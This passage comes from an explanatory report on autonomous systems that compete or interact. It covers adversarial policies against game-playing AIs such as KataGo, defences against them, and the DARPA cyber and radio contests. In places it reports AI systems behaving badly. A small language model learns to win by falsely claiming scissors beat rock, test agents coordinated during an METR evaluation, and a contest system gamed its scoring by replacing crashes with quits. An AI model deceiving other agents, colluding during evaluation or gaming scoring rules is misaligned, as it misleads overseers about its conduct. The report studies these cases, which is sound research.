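where *u*(σ, π) is the opponent's average payoff from playing σ against π, and *v* is the opponent's payoff in equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors *v* is 0, so the program that always plays rock has an exploitability of 1, the maximum. A program that plays rock half the time and the other two a quarter each has an exploitability of 0.25, since paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter. Playing all three equally often brings it down to 0, but that policy also earns nothing from the club's members. The policy with the best record at the club is the easiest to beat, and the safe one breaks even with everybody.

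Calculating exactly how badly a policy can be beaten requires finding the best possible opponent, which is infeasible in a game like Go, with roughly 10^172 possible positions. Researchers instead freeze the policy, train an opponent against it and measure how much that opponent wins. A successful attack proves that the policy has a weakness, but the result is only a lower bound because the attacker may have trained too little to find a weakness or exploit it fully.

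Ordinary matches are a poor substitute for testing a system against an opponent trained to beat it. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) reports that card-game programs were closely matched when they played each other but 28 points apart against such an opponent. However, the comparison rests on one training run per program.

### Strangers from another training run

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much policies depend on the particular opponents they trained with. In their laser-tag game, two agents move around a map and see only the squares near them. An agent that hits the other twice with its beam scores a point and sends the other back to a starting position. Each agent learned independently, treating the other as part of its environment.

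Lanctot and colleagues repeated the training several times, changing only the starting value of the random-number generator. They paired player 1 from each run with player 2 from every run and had each pair play 100 games. If D is the average score of pairs that trained together and O is the average score of pairs from different runs, the fraction of the score lost against an unfamiliar opponent is (D − O)/D. They call the underlying effect joint-policy correlation.

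| Game | Trained together (D) | Different runs (O) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, smaller map | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% |
| Laser tag, larger map | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% |
| Gathering apples | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% |
| Reaching a destination | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2.2% |

These scores combine both players' points, so the drop in laser tag means the agents hit each other less often. It doesn't show that either gained an advantage. Much of their apparent skill at hunting was presumably familiarity with one rival's habits. The drop almost vanished in games where each agent could do well regardless of the other's moves. Combat is more like laser tag than those games, and a rival's weapon will differ from the training opponents in much more than a random seed.

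Such a habit can be very simple. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) describes a simulated cook, trained to share a cramped kitchen, that relied on both cooks always moving clockwise around each other. This worked until the researchers trained a partner to break the pattern.

### Opponents that never stand up

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) deliberately tried to make trained agents fail, unlike the researchers in the laser-tag experiment. They used the simulated robots that Bansal and colleagues had trained by self-play, and for each robot they trained a new opponent, called an adversarial policy, solely to beat it.

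In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker and cross a finishing line. A normal blocker wins 47 per cent of the time. The adversarial blocker wins 86 per cent of the time, although it never stands up. It collapses into a contorted position, and the runner falls over without being touched. The original robots had trained for at least 680 million time steps. Their adversaries trained for 20 million, which took about eight hours on four processor cores.

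To find out why the runner fell, Gleave and colleagues "masked" it by replacing its readings of the blocker's position with a fixed, typical starting position. Masking hurt the runner against a normal blocker, whose win rate rose from 47 to 78 per cent. Against the adversarial blocker, however, the masked runner won 99 per cent of the time. Masking changed neither player's policy, so the sight of the adversarial blocker must have caused the falls.

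Strange behaviour alone was usually not enough to beat the trained system. Opponents that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1 per cent of the time in this game and in sumo, though they won 30 to 50 per cent of the time in a penalty shoot-out. This is moderately reassuring about accidental encounters between weapons, because a rival's machine will be unfamiliar but may not have been optimised to confuse this particular system. It is less reassuring if the rival's engineers keep whichever versions do best against that system, because they are then running the same search for a winning opponent, only more slowly.

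The attack's success also varied with the victim and the type of body. An adversarial sumo wrestler loses if it falls, so it learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88 per cent of matches, but against two other victims it did worse than normal opponents did. Four-legged wrestlers were harder to fool than humanoids, possibly because they observe fewer joint positions that an opponent can manipulate.

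An opponent can in principle disrupt a trained system without touching it. *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a simulated pedestrian that could influence a robot only by being seen. The pedestrian learned to loiter near a corner, which made the robot freeze.

### The ring of stones

The wrestlers were far from expert, so their failures might have reflected poor general ability. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) therefore attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo learned by self-play and searches ahead before each move. The amount of search is measured in "visits" to possible positions, and at 4,096 visits a move KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

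The attackers could feed any position to a copy of KataGo's neural network and see its output, but couldn't inspect the network's internal settings. Their first adversary tricked KataGo, which was playing without search, into passing while behind on points, which ended the game early. The adversary won 99.9 per cent of games after training with 0.13 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. A hand-written rule against premature passing stopped this attack completely.

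The researchers then attacked the repaired program and found a more serious weakness. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large group of stones in a ring, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, and the estimate often drops only one move before the capture. Against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits, the adversary won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games. At ten million visits, which take over an hour a move on good consumer hardware, it still won 72 per cent of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo.

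The adversary that beats KataGo is a bad Go player. Amateurs beat it, and KataGo beats those amateurs, which forms a cycle like rock-paper-scissors. Rankings based on skill can't represent this cycle, so a commander who has seen only that system A beats B and B beats C can't infer that A will beat C.

People could also carry out the attack. One of the paper's authors, a strong Go player, studied the adversary's games and then, without help from a computer, won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones, an advantage that would be expected to let a human professional beat anyone. Other players have used the same attack against several other leading Go programs.

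### Three defences

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its practice games from ring positions. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two of their own in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* One was nine rounds of training in which an attacker learned to beat KataGo and KataGo then learned to beat that attacker. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional neural network with a vision transformer. A convolutional network builds up information about the board from small neighbourhoods, while a vision transformer can relate distant points directly.

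| Defence | Earlier attackers' success | Newly trained attackers' success |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions | The original attacker never won | 91% at 512 visits; another attacker won 56% at 65,536 visits against a later version |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Low single-digit percentages | 81% at 512 visits; another attacker won 42% at 65,536 visits |
| Vision transformer | The original attacker won 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits |

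The 91 per cent came from a new trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then cannot recapture because of the rule against repeating a position. The other successful attacks in the last column used rings again, with slightly different shapes or stones inside. A human who understands the original trick can defend against these variants without much trouble, but KataGo had apparently learned to recognise the examples without learning what they had in common.

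The defences still made attacks harder. For instance, the attacker that won 81 per cent of its games against the nine-round defence at 512 visits won only 4 per cent at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that training against one fixed attack takes much less computing than finding it. In their nine rounds, the attackers used 18 times as much computing as the defenders. This is encouraging for a developer who already has the attack, but an enemy needs to find only one attack that the developer missed.

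The transformer result rules out the convolutional network as the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play instead. A program that plays only against equals with the same blind spot never loses because of it.

### Are larger models harder to exploit?

Research has not clearly established whether larger models withstand attacks better, and most of it concerns hostile images or prompts rather than opponents that move and react. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that image models' error rates fell by about 13 percentage points with each tenfold increase in model size. But the attacks were random noise, masks and standard sets of altered images. None were tailored to the model being tested, so they resemble Gleave and colleagues' limp opponents more than their trained ones.

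Larger language models mainly require more computing to break with tailored attacks. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) compared models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Breaking the larger ones took up to 20 times as much computing, yet the attacks succeeded about as often. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), models ten times larger needed about 62 per cent fewer examples to learn to resist an attack. When the researchers trained the models on a weaker attack than the one in the test, no model of any size reached the target level of resistance. As with KataGo, the choice of training opponent limited the benefit of extra capacity.

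Giving a system more time to compute can also help. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that two OpenAI reasoning models became significantly more robust when they used more computing per answer, whereas larger-scale initial training alone had helped little or not at all. Extra search similarly made KataGo more robust, though it remained vulnerable even with ten million visits.

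In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model against GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model whose weights were fixed and which was set to low reasoning effort. The two models had to divide coins. Each held rock, paper or scissors, and the coins were worth ten times as much to the model with the winning hand. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to exploit the large one. For example, it would claim that scissors beat rock and that it therefore deserved more coins, and the large model would give in.

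Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested six current language models in a version of matching pennies where the prize for matching on one option was four times the prize for matching on the other. In equilibrium, the player who wants to match still picks each option half the time, because any preference would help the opponent. When the models reasoned before answering, all six picked the option with the large prize in at least 95 per cent of replies. An opponent who expected this would earn at least 30 per cent more than in equilibrium. Several models calculated the correct odds but then argued for a single choice.

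A random-number tool helped the models that used it. Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna consulted it in most decisions, and Foster could detect no exploitable pattern in their choices. An opponent could still make gains of about 4 to 14 per cent against the other four, partly because some stopped using the tool when the large prize appeared. These gains were calculated from recorded choices, and no live opponent tried to achieve them. None of the models is its maker's strongest. The lesson for weapons developers is that software that must be unpredictable should get its random choices from a separate device and be made to follow them.

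### Training against varied opponents

Training against a wider set of opponents is one way to address the gaps that a narrow set may leave. Piche and colleagues saved earlier versions of their agent and used them as some of its training opponents. In one negotiation game, this raised the average score from 83, the level of purely greedy play, to 111. However, without a second component that trained agents to reward cooperation and punish greed, the agents became greedy in every run.

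League training adds opponents that are trained only to find weaknesses. DeepMind used it for AlphaStar, a StarCraft II program that in 2019 placed above 99.8 per cent of ranked human players. Its league had three main agents and nine of these opponents, called "exploiters", and kept past versions of all twelve to train against. Each of the twelve trained for 44 days on 32 specialised processors, or nearly 17,000 processor-days in total. Few weapons developers could repeat that much training for every software release.

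Lanctot and colleagues' own remedy, policy-space response oracles, builds up a population systematically:

1. Start with one policy for each side.
2. Play every policy against every opposing policy and record the average results in a table.
3. Use the table to calculate a mixture of policies for each side, for example the equilibrium mixture.
4. Train a new policy for each side that does as well as possible against the other side's mixture.
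5. Add the new policies to the table and repeat.

In rock-paper-scissors, two sides that start with rock will add paper and then scissors, and the table contains the real equilibrium only once it includes all three. The game is a worst case because the method has to find every option before it is safe. A contest with thousands of tactics that beat each other in circles could take thousands of rounds. Each round requires a full training run, and the table has *K*^*n* entries for *n* players with *K* policies each. With 100 policies each, two players need 10,000 entries and three need a million.

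To save time, Lanctot and colleagues also built a version that trains a fixed number of levels in parallel. On the larger laser-tag map, it cut the loss in score against unfamiliar opponents from 71.7 to 15.0 per cent. The agents scored slightly less with their own training partners, 18.72 instead of 20.15, but this drop seems small compared with the improvement. Going from five levels to ten hardly reduced the loss, so more of the same training would probably not have eliminated it.

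Training each new policy against a mixture of the existing population is proven to reach equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games if every new policy is a perfect response to that mixture. Reinforcement learning finds only approximate responses and may miss a tactic, as the seekers in the hide-and-seek experiment missed box riding for hundreds of millions of games. Outside zero-sum games, the population can also become too specialised in one of several equilibria. Wang and colleagues and Tseng and colleagues both describe such methods as promising for Go, but neither team tested them. However varied a population is, all its members are trained in the developer's simulator, which relies on the developer's guesses about the enemy's speed, sensors and aims.

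A system that keeps learning in the field would not have fixed gaps, and Tseng and colleagues suggest this as a possible defence. But the opponent could then manipulate what the system learns. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) found that a learning opponent could steer what a small language model learned, in some games to the model's disadvantage.

### How much access does an attacker need?

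Gleave's and Wang's attackers could practise against the real victim for as long as they liked, which no army will let its enemy do. If a duel between drones takes 1,000 decisions, the 20 million decisions that Gleave's adversaries needed would amount to 20,000 duels. KataGo's history supports the objection that real opponents would get too little practice. People had played with the program since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the ring before their adversary found it, so years of repeated encounters were apparently not enough.

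Captured hardware, such as the computing modules that Ukrainian investigators took from Russian drones, weakens the objection considerably. Engineers can stage the 20,000 duels in a simulator if such a module still runs or they can copy its software. They would also need a good model of the drone's sensors and flight. Without one, their attack might exploit errors in the simulator and fail against the drone.

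An attacker may also be able to practise on a system similar to its target. Without further training, the adversary that had learned to beat KataGo won 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Those rates would be low for a weapon, but they are remarkable given that the adversary loses to amateurs. Humans understood the idea behind the ring and used it against other programs far more successfully. If opposing armies build on the same public software, each could practise on that software without capturing any of the other's equipment.

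Attackers can also train an imitation of the victim. *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (2025) does this using records of what the victims observed and how they acted. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that learning an imitation requires at least these paired records. In a war, the enemy can film how a drone moves but must guess what its sensors reported. The objection therefore holds up well if the enemy has only watched a system in battle, but poorly if the enemy has an intact copy.

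An attack that works may stop working when the victim's software changes. Attacks on an early version of KataGo worked poorly against later ones. After the developer added the ring positions to KataGo's training, Wang and colleagues' adversary needed another 1,155 processor-days of training to win 47 per cent of its games at 4,096 visits. With 100 processors, that takes less than twelve days. If the developer released a new version every two weeks, an enemy who obtained each one on its first day and needed that long to retrain would have a little over two days to use the attack before the next version appeared.

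## What happened in DARPA's cyber and radio contests between machines?

In the Cyber Grand Challenge, every competitor was both attacker and target, and each could change its own software during play. The programs that beat KataGo, by contrast, trained against a target that could not change while they attacked it. DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016 before 5,000 people, according to its *“Mayhem” Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016). Seven computer systems spent more than eight hours breaking into each other's software and repairing their own, without any human help.

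From 2016 to 2019 DARPA also ran the Spectrum Collaboration Challenge, in which rival radio networks had to share the same frequencies. Both contests brought together autonomous systems from separate teams, and competitors from both have published their data.

### Attack, patch and score

The final was modeled on capture the flag, a hacking game in which each team defends its own copies of a set of programs while breaking into everyone else's. *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (Team Shellphish, 2017) is an unusually frank account of the rules and the team's own mistakes.

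The organisers gave all seven systems identical copies of 82 programs over 95 rounds, each at least five minutes long. In any round, a system could submit an exploit, an input that takes control of a rival's copy or extracts secret data (a "flag") from it. It could also submit a patch, a changed version of its own copy meant to resist attack. Systems could filter incoming traffic too, but only two teams did, because nobody could predict how much the filters would slow their programs down.

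The organisers ran every exploit and installed every patch, and the machines never connected to each other directly. An exploit took effect one round after submission and a patch two rounds after. The program being patched was out of service for the round in between, when rivals could download the new version.

For each program in each round, a system earned

points = availability × security × attack

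where

- availability ran from 0 (broken) to 100 (as fast and functional as the original);
- security was 2 if no rival had broken into the program that round and 1 if any had;
- attack was 1 plus the share of the six opponents that the system's own exploit had beaten.

A healthy program that nobody broke into earned 100 × 2 × 1 = 200 points a round, even if its owner did nothing. A break-in cut this score to 100, and installing a patch cut it to zero for one round. Patching a program that nobody was attacking therefore lost the owner 200 points. The patch then saved 100 points in each later round in which it prevented a break-in, so it raised the owner's total only if it prevented break-ins in more than two rounds.

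| System | Team | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | ForAllSecure | 270,042 |
| Xandra | TECHx | 262,036 |
| Mechanical Phish | Shellphish | 254,452 |
| Rubeus | DeepRed | 251,759 |
| Galactica | CodeJitsu | 247,534 |
| Jima | CSDS | 246,437 |
| Crspy | Disekt | 236,248 |

The last-placed system scored 87 per cent of the winner's total, mostly because the rules awarded so many points for leaving a working program alone.

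### A rule built on a wrong guess

Mechanical Phish, built by a group at the University of California, Santa Barbara, was in some ways the best system in the contest. It captured 402 flags from 15 programs, more than any rival, and rivals broke into only 12 of its own programs, the fewest of any system. Its patching rule hurt its score most. It patched every program once, almost as soon as the program appeared. If it already had an exploit ready, it delayed the patch by one round so that the exploit could run first.

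Shellphish overestimated how many programs its rivals would exploit. It expected about 70 per cent, because about that share had crashed in the qualifying event, where a crash counted as a successful attack. The final required a working exploit, which is much harder to produce. Mechanical Phish found exploitable crashes in more than 40 programs but turned only 15 into exploits, partly because of bugs. Jima, which lost flags on more programs than any other system, lost them on only 18 of the 82, or 22 per cent.

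The scoring formula shows how much this guess mattered. Assuming patches work perfectly and don't slow the program, if rivals exploit 70 per cent of programs, patching everything raises a team's score on average when each attack would otherwise have lasted at least three rounds. At Jima's rate of 22 per cent, it does so only if each attack would have lasted more than nine rounds, and the rules guaranteed a program only ten rounds in play.

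The patches also did more damage than Shellphish expected. In earlier tests, fewer than 2 per cent had broken a program or slowed it unacceptably. In the final, Mechanical Phish produced patches for 78 programs and had to withdraw 17 of them. Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues (2018) recall in *Mechanical Phish* that the team, encouraged by the earlier tests, had chosen the rule only a few hours before the start.

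Afterwards, Team Shellphish recalculated their score under other strategies:

| Strategy | Score | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Patch every program (what happened) | 254,452 | 3rd |
| Never patch | 267,065 | 2nd |
| Patch a program only after attacking it | 271,506 | 1st |
| Do nothing at all | 255,678 | 3rd |

Patching after attacking works well because if Mechanical Phish could exploit a program, a similar system probably could too, or could copy the exploit after seeing it used. This inference would be less reliable against an opponent that worked in a completely different way.

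### How far to trust the recalculation

In the two scenarios without patches, the team assumed that once any system launched an exploit against another, the exploit would succeed against Mechanical Phish in that round and every later one. This probably makes those two scores too low, since some exploits would have failed. The recalculation also holds the rivals' behaviour and scores fixed, which makes the new rankings less certain than they look.

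If Mechanical Phish had been less protected, its opponents would have had one more system to exploit. Each additional opponent that a system exploits raises its attack factor by one-sixth, which is worth about 33 points a round on a healthy program. In the best scenario, Mechanical Phish leads Mayhem by only 1,464 points. That lead would have disappeared if Mayhem's exploits had worked against Mechanical Phish in 44 more cases, counting each program in each round separately.

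Rivals might also have held back exploits because everyone had patched against them. If so, an unpatched system would have faced more attacks. Team Shellphish doubt that this happened often, because ForAllSecure patched only 10 programs, so an attacker nearly always had at least one unpatched target and little reason to hold back. That argument seems sound for this contest, but it depends on how one rival behaved.

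Measurement was another problem. The seven systems should have had identical availability scores in a program's first round, before any patch could take effect, but the averages ranged from 98.2 per cent for Mechanical Phish to 99.9 per cent for Jima. This difference is larger than the gap between third and fourth place. DARPA (2016) confirmed the first two places the next morning but took until 7 August to verify the third.

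The comparison between Shellphish's own strategies is more reliable than the new rankings. Never patching scores 12,613 points more than always patching, and the team estimated that the out-of-service rounds alone lost about 17,000 points. Doing nothing beats the actual result by only 1,226 points, so the two are better treated as a tie. Even so, it is remarkable that a system a dozen people had spent about three months building scored no better than doing nothing.

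### The winner that stopped playing

Mayhem won the final by 8,006 points despite breaking down halfway through. By round 49, when it captured its last flag, it had exploited ten programs, compared with six for Mechanical Phish, and was in the lead. It was offline for most of the second half, but its unhacked programs kept earning 200 points a round, and it lost no more points to patching.

Shoshitaishvili and colleagues treat this as a lesson in understanding the rules of the game. Mayhem's failure was a malfunction, but its effect on Mayhem's score depended on the other six systems. If they had been able to exploit most of the programs, a defender that had stopped responding would have lost half its points on each program they exploited.

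No team could have discovered this beforehand by playing its rivals, because each of DARPA's practice sessions included only one team. The sessions were held at unannounced times, lasted about 30 minutes (five rounds), and tested whether a system could communicate with the organisers' server.

### Traps that caught the wrong target

DARPA let every system download its rivals' patches, so that nobody could rely on a patch that worked only because it was secret. Shellphish worried that a rival might install one of Mechanical Phish's patches as its own, so Mechanical Phish put a backdoor into every patch it submitted. A secret four-byte code opened the backdoor, which then set one of 524,288 possible puzzles. Shellphish had worked out all the answers in advance, but a rival would have needed about four billion guesses on average, with ten seconds to make them. The team describes no case in which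 a rival fell into this trap.

The patches also contained decoys for automated attackers. Some code appeared to leak secret data, but through a channel that attackers could not read. Other code looked like an easy way to take control of the program but scrambled whatever the attacker sent. A rival system that targeted either decoy would waste time on an exploit that could not work.

Shellphish set another trap to stop rivals from studying its patches. Hackers often run unfamiliar software inside QEMU, a program that imitates a computer's processor. While building its system, the team had found that QEMU hangs forever when it calculates the square root of a certain kind of malformed number, so it added that calculation to its patches. The trap instead froze the organisers' public display, which also relied on QEMU, while it was showing an attempted exploit against one of Mechanical Phish's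 patched programs.

This is a small, harmless example of an unintended interaction. A defender's trap, a rival's attack and a bystander's software together produced a result that none of the three owners wanted. The interaction was simple, and anyone who knew about both the trap and the display could easily have predicted it. But as in many of the earlier examples, each owner's part was secret from the others.

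Fear of the traps seems to have had a larger effect than the traps themselves. Shellphish did not run their heavier analysis on rivals' patches because the patches might have crashed or clogged their tools, and they knew of no other team that took the risk. Although DARPA had made the patches public, the machines mostly attacked the original versions. An army that recovers the software from an enemy drone would face the same risk in running it, which somewhat weakens the advantage of captured hardware.

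### Bugs that needed no opponent

Many of the failures in the final would have happened even if the opponents had done nothing. A stray line of code stopped Mechanical Phish from attacking any challenge made up of several programs working together. Two of its components sometimes had different values for the current round, so it submitted several different patches for the same program and lost a round of points each time.

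Another bug made the system download the game's entire network traffic history every minute. The amount soon became too large to handle, and the system stopped analysing traffic after round 15. Practice sessions of five rounds were too short to reveal the problem.

A failure that is harder to classify began in round 39, when Mechanical Phish patched a single program. In the next two rounds, the measured performance of all its other patched programs fell sharply, although those programs had not changed. Mechanical Phish was designed to withdraw any patch that performed badly, so it withdrew all of them, lost points and left the programs less secure. The organisers' measurements of one program had apparently affected those of the rest, and two other teams told Shellphish that they had seen the same effect.

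This resembles what Perrow called a normal accident, but the hidden connection ran through the organisers' equipment, and there is no evidence that a rival's actions triggered the failure. Testing the patches one at a time would not have revealed it.

The contest provides little evidence about fast exchanges between opponents. Under the rules, an attack, a patch and a second attack adapted to that patch took at least ten minutes. Mechanical Phish also meant to patch each program only once, so there was usually no second reply. Most of the reacting was done in advance by the humans who built the systems, as they guessed what their rivals would do. With so few rounds, even a pair of systems with a high loop gain would have had little opportunity to run out of control.

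### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's next contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, ran from 2023 to 2025 and did not pit systems directly against each other. Seven finalists, chosen from 42 teams, used large language models to find and repair flaws in widely used open-source software. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analysed the final in *SoK*. The systems worked without human help for about 143 hours, each with $85,000 of computing and $50,000 of language model access.

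Every system worked in its own isolated network. A rival could affect its score only through the judges, who tested each patch against the flaw-triggering inputs that all seven teams had found. A team could lose points if a competitor had found a way around its patch, but the competitor could not attack that team's system or respond to its changes.

Many of the systems still failed when they had no opponents. The winner, Atlantis, scored 392.8 points. Buttercup came second with 219.4, although it showed no activity after the third of seven phases. RoboDuck stopped after the fourth phase and came third with 210.7. It lost 16.3 points for inaccurate submissions and would otherwise have come second. Lacrosse, which came last, produced more than 1,200 inputs for a single flaw, ran out of computing resources and crashed.

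Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that reliably applied standard techniques would have finished in the top three. This finding helps in judging the 2016 contest because long autonomous operation is hard enough to break many systems by itself. A crash during a contest between machines is therefore weak evidence that their interaction caused it.

In the 2016 contest, an inactive system kept collecting points for programs that nobody had hacked, while in the 2025 contest an inactive system earned nothing more. Zhang and colleagues list having systems attack each other's patches as an idea for future editions. Such a contest would set systems much more capable than those of 2016 against each other.

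Language-model agents have also interacted in ways that nobody planned. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that OpenAI's test agents had coordinated with each other during an evaluation in July, although those agents were all on one side.

### Radios that had to share

Regulators have traditionally given each user of the radio spectrum a fixed band, which is wasted whenever that user isn't transmitting. According to DARPA's *Spectrum Collaboration Challenge*, the contest aimed to get radios to work together on strategies for using the spectrum better. Each team wrote software for a network of ten radios. The network had to find free frequencies on its own while four rival networks did the same.

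The matches took place in Colosseum, a radio emulator that DARPA built for the contest. Its radios are real hardware, but their signals don't travel through open air. Instead, the emulator reproduces how each signal would reach each receiver in a setting such as a city street or a shopping mall. This let teams compete under the same conditions. *ChARM* (2022), a later study that used Colosseum, notes that emulation also protects experiments from outside interference.

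Hill (2018), in *Jammers, wildfires and malls*, counts 256 radio units in Colosseum. US Ignite's *Spectrum Collaboration Challenge Championship Dominates MWC LA Stage* lists 128 radios with two antennas each, which is probably the same equipment. If every unit can affect every other, Colosseum must emulate 256 × 255 = 65,280 paths.

The networks could communicate with their rivals through a common protocol, the CIRN Interaction Language (a CIRN is a collaborative intelligent radio network). It ran over a separate data link, so it still worked when the contested frequencies were full. In *Deep Learning for Frame Error Prediction using a DARPA Spectrum Collaboration Challenge* (2020), Jameel, Mohamed and colleagues, who competed for Purdue University, explain that rivals reported their frequencies, radio locations and transmission power. The Purdue network used these reports to calculate how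 much signal to expect at each of its own radios, and measured the actual signal every tenth of a second.

### Scoring that punished greed

Each network earned points for carrying various data streams, such as voice calls, while meeting requirements for delay and speed. It also had to keep its rivals' performance above set thresholds, so a network that took over every frequency would score badly even though it could easily carry its own data.

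This rule was especially strict at the qualifying event in December 2018. Hill reports that in the last round, each of five networks first used its own fixed 5 megahertz of spectrum to set a baseline score. The organisers then removed the boundaries. To succeed, a team had to beat its own baseline while all four rivals beat theirs.

If the five networks shared 25 megahertz and one took 9, the other four would average 4 each, less than in the baseline. They would probably do worse unless they used it more efficiently, and if any of them fell short, the network that took 9 would fail too. All five can improve only if each uses frequencies that the others don't need at that moment.

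Tying the teams' success together also means that one team's faults can make its rivals fail. If each network beat its baseline in 80 per cent of matches, independently of the others, all five would beat their baselines together in only 33 per cent. Each team had five attempts, so it would still have an 86 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

Six of the fifteen teams succeeded, and DARPA paid each of them $750,000 (DARPA, 2018). This is reasonably good evidence that independently built radios can share frequencies better than fixed bands allow. It doesn't show that they do so reliably, since a team needed only one success in five attempts and nine teams never managed it. DARPA's programme manager, Paul Tilghman, reported "glimmers of success" for 50 radios sharing the same environment. The event also included an unannounced scenario with hostile jammers.

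### Did the radios collide?

Networks that share frequencies risk repeatedly switching to the same channel. Suppose two networks detect the same free channel, move there, interfere with each other and look for a new one. If both follow the rule "take the quietest channel" and measure the same conditions, they will choose the same channel again, and this can continue indefinitely. Reports of current frequency use don't prevent this if both networks decide before either has reported its move.

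Choosing channels at random would help networks avoid repeated clashes. If two networks each pick at random from four free channels, they clash a quarter of the time, and the chance of five clashes in a row is about one in a thousand.

The published evidence doesn't establish whether or how often such chases occurred. Jameel and colleagues recorded more than 18 million frames (short blocks of transmitted data) in selected matches from the last two practice events before the final. They randomised some of the factors that determined their network's choice of channel in one event and used a fixed strategy in the other.

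| | Randomised factors | Fixed strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Matches analysed | 25 | 59 |
| Average channel changes per link | 35 | 21 |
| Frames received with errors | 32.9% | 27.4% |

The figures can't show how many errors came from collisions. More channel changes were associated with more errors, which is consistent with the radios interfering with each other. But frames also fail when the receiver is far away or the signal is weak, and the matches in the two events were different. Measured noise was one of the best predictors of errors, but a link can be noisy even when no rival is transmitting nearby.

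Some indirect evidence suggests that collisions did happen. Jameel and colleagues mention research in which a neural network learned to detect collisions in teams' data from the contest, so the data probably contained some. Hill also reports that DARPA's commentators analysed numerous matches that went wrong, but does not describe the causes.

In the qualifying event of the Cyber Grand Challenge, a program lost defence points if an input crashed it. Team Shellphish found that at least one team's system had replaced crashing instructions with a command to quit. The program then stopped without technically crashing, so the team earned defence points for simply removing whatever part of the program was causing trouble. Neither Hill's report nor DARPA's announcement of the radio contest's winners mentions a radio network that exploited a loophole in the scoring.

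### The radio final

Ten teams reached the final in Los Angeles in October 2019 (DARPA, 2019). The first five rounds each used a different scenario, such as a gradual loss of available bandwidth or a sudden surge in demand. After each round, the two lowest-scoring teams played each other and the loser was eliminated. The remaining five teams then played a sixth round, in which they also had to avoid interfering with sensitive older radios.

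GatorWings, from the University of Florida, beat MarmotE by one point and won $2 million. MarmotE led until the last five minutes, according to Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt team wins $1M in DARPA spectrum challenge finale* (2019). DARPA emphasised that GatorWings used reinforcement learning to make the best use of each free part of the spectrum. A one-point win is weak evidence that reinforcement learning worked better than the other teams' methods.

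The final's prize points depended on each team's rank in a round, so the teams' interests partly conflicted. Once all of a network's rivals had cleared their thresholds, giving up a frequency to help one of them further gained the network nothing and could lower its rank. The scoring rewarded enough cooperation to keep rivals working, but beyond that point the contest was close to zero-sum.

DARPA said the final was further proof that cooperating radios could beat fixed allocation, but its announcement gave no figures for the comparison. The 2018 baseline test is better evidence for the claim.

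### What the radios had that armies lack

In the Cyber Grand Challenge, a successful attack raised the attacker's score and halved what the victim earned from that program. The systems hid their intentions, planted decoys and avoided examining each other's code. In the radio contest, a network that pushed a rival below its threshold lowered its own score. The networks regularly reported their activity to each other, and according to DARPA, the top three succeeded partly by cooperating with their competitors.

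The shared protocol and shared reward probably reduced conflict between the radios, but the contest can't show how much each contributed, because the baseline in Hill's account kept the networks in separate bands. A direct test would let the same networks compete for the same frequencies without the protocol, and then without the penalty for harming rivals. The radio and cyber contests also involved different tasks. Two radios can both benefit from a channel by using it at different times, whereas a stolen flag benefits only the system that took it.

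Opposing armies could in principle build a common protocol, but they would have strong reasons not to use this one honestly. A military radio that reported its position, frequency and power to the enemy would be easy to jam or destroy, and a false report could send the enemy's weapons to the wrong place. An army also normally loses nothing when its opponent's radios stop working.

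## What happens when radars and jammers learn from each other?

In electronic warfare, each side tries to disrupt the enemy's radars and radios while protecting its own. A radar transmits pulses and detects their echoes from aircraft or ships. A jammer transmits signals that drown out or imitate those echoes. Cognitive electronic warfare adds software that learns from the enemy's behaviour during the encounter. If a radar and a jammer both have such software, each trains on the other's transmissions. Unlike the networks in DARPA's radio contest, the radar and jammer gain nothing from cooperating.

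IEEE's *Radar countermeasures* describes several ways a jammer can use its power. Spot jamming concentrates the power on one frequency, so the jammer has to know which one the radar is using. Barrage jamming spreads the power over many frequencies, so a 1,000-watt jammer covering four channels can put only 250 watts on each. Deception jamming stores the radar's pulses in a digital radio frequency memory and sends back altered copies, which make targets appear at a false distance or speed.

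### The threat library

A conventional jammer relies on a library of known signals. Its receiver measures features such as frequency, bandwidth and the interval between pulses, and its software searches a database for a radar with the same features, as Rohde & Schwarz's *Improving the capabilities of cognitive radar ew systems* explains. The jammer then applies the countermeasure stored for that radar. American F-22 and F-35 fighters carry such libraries, according to The National Interest.

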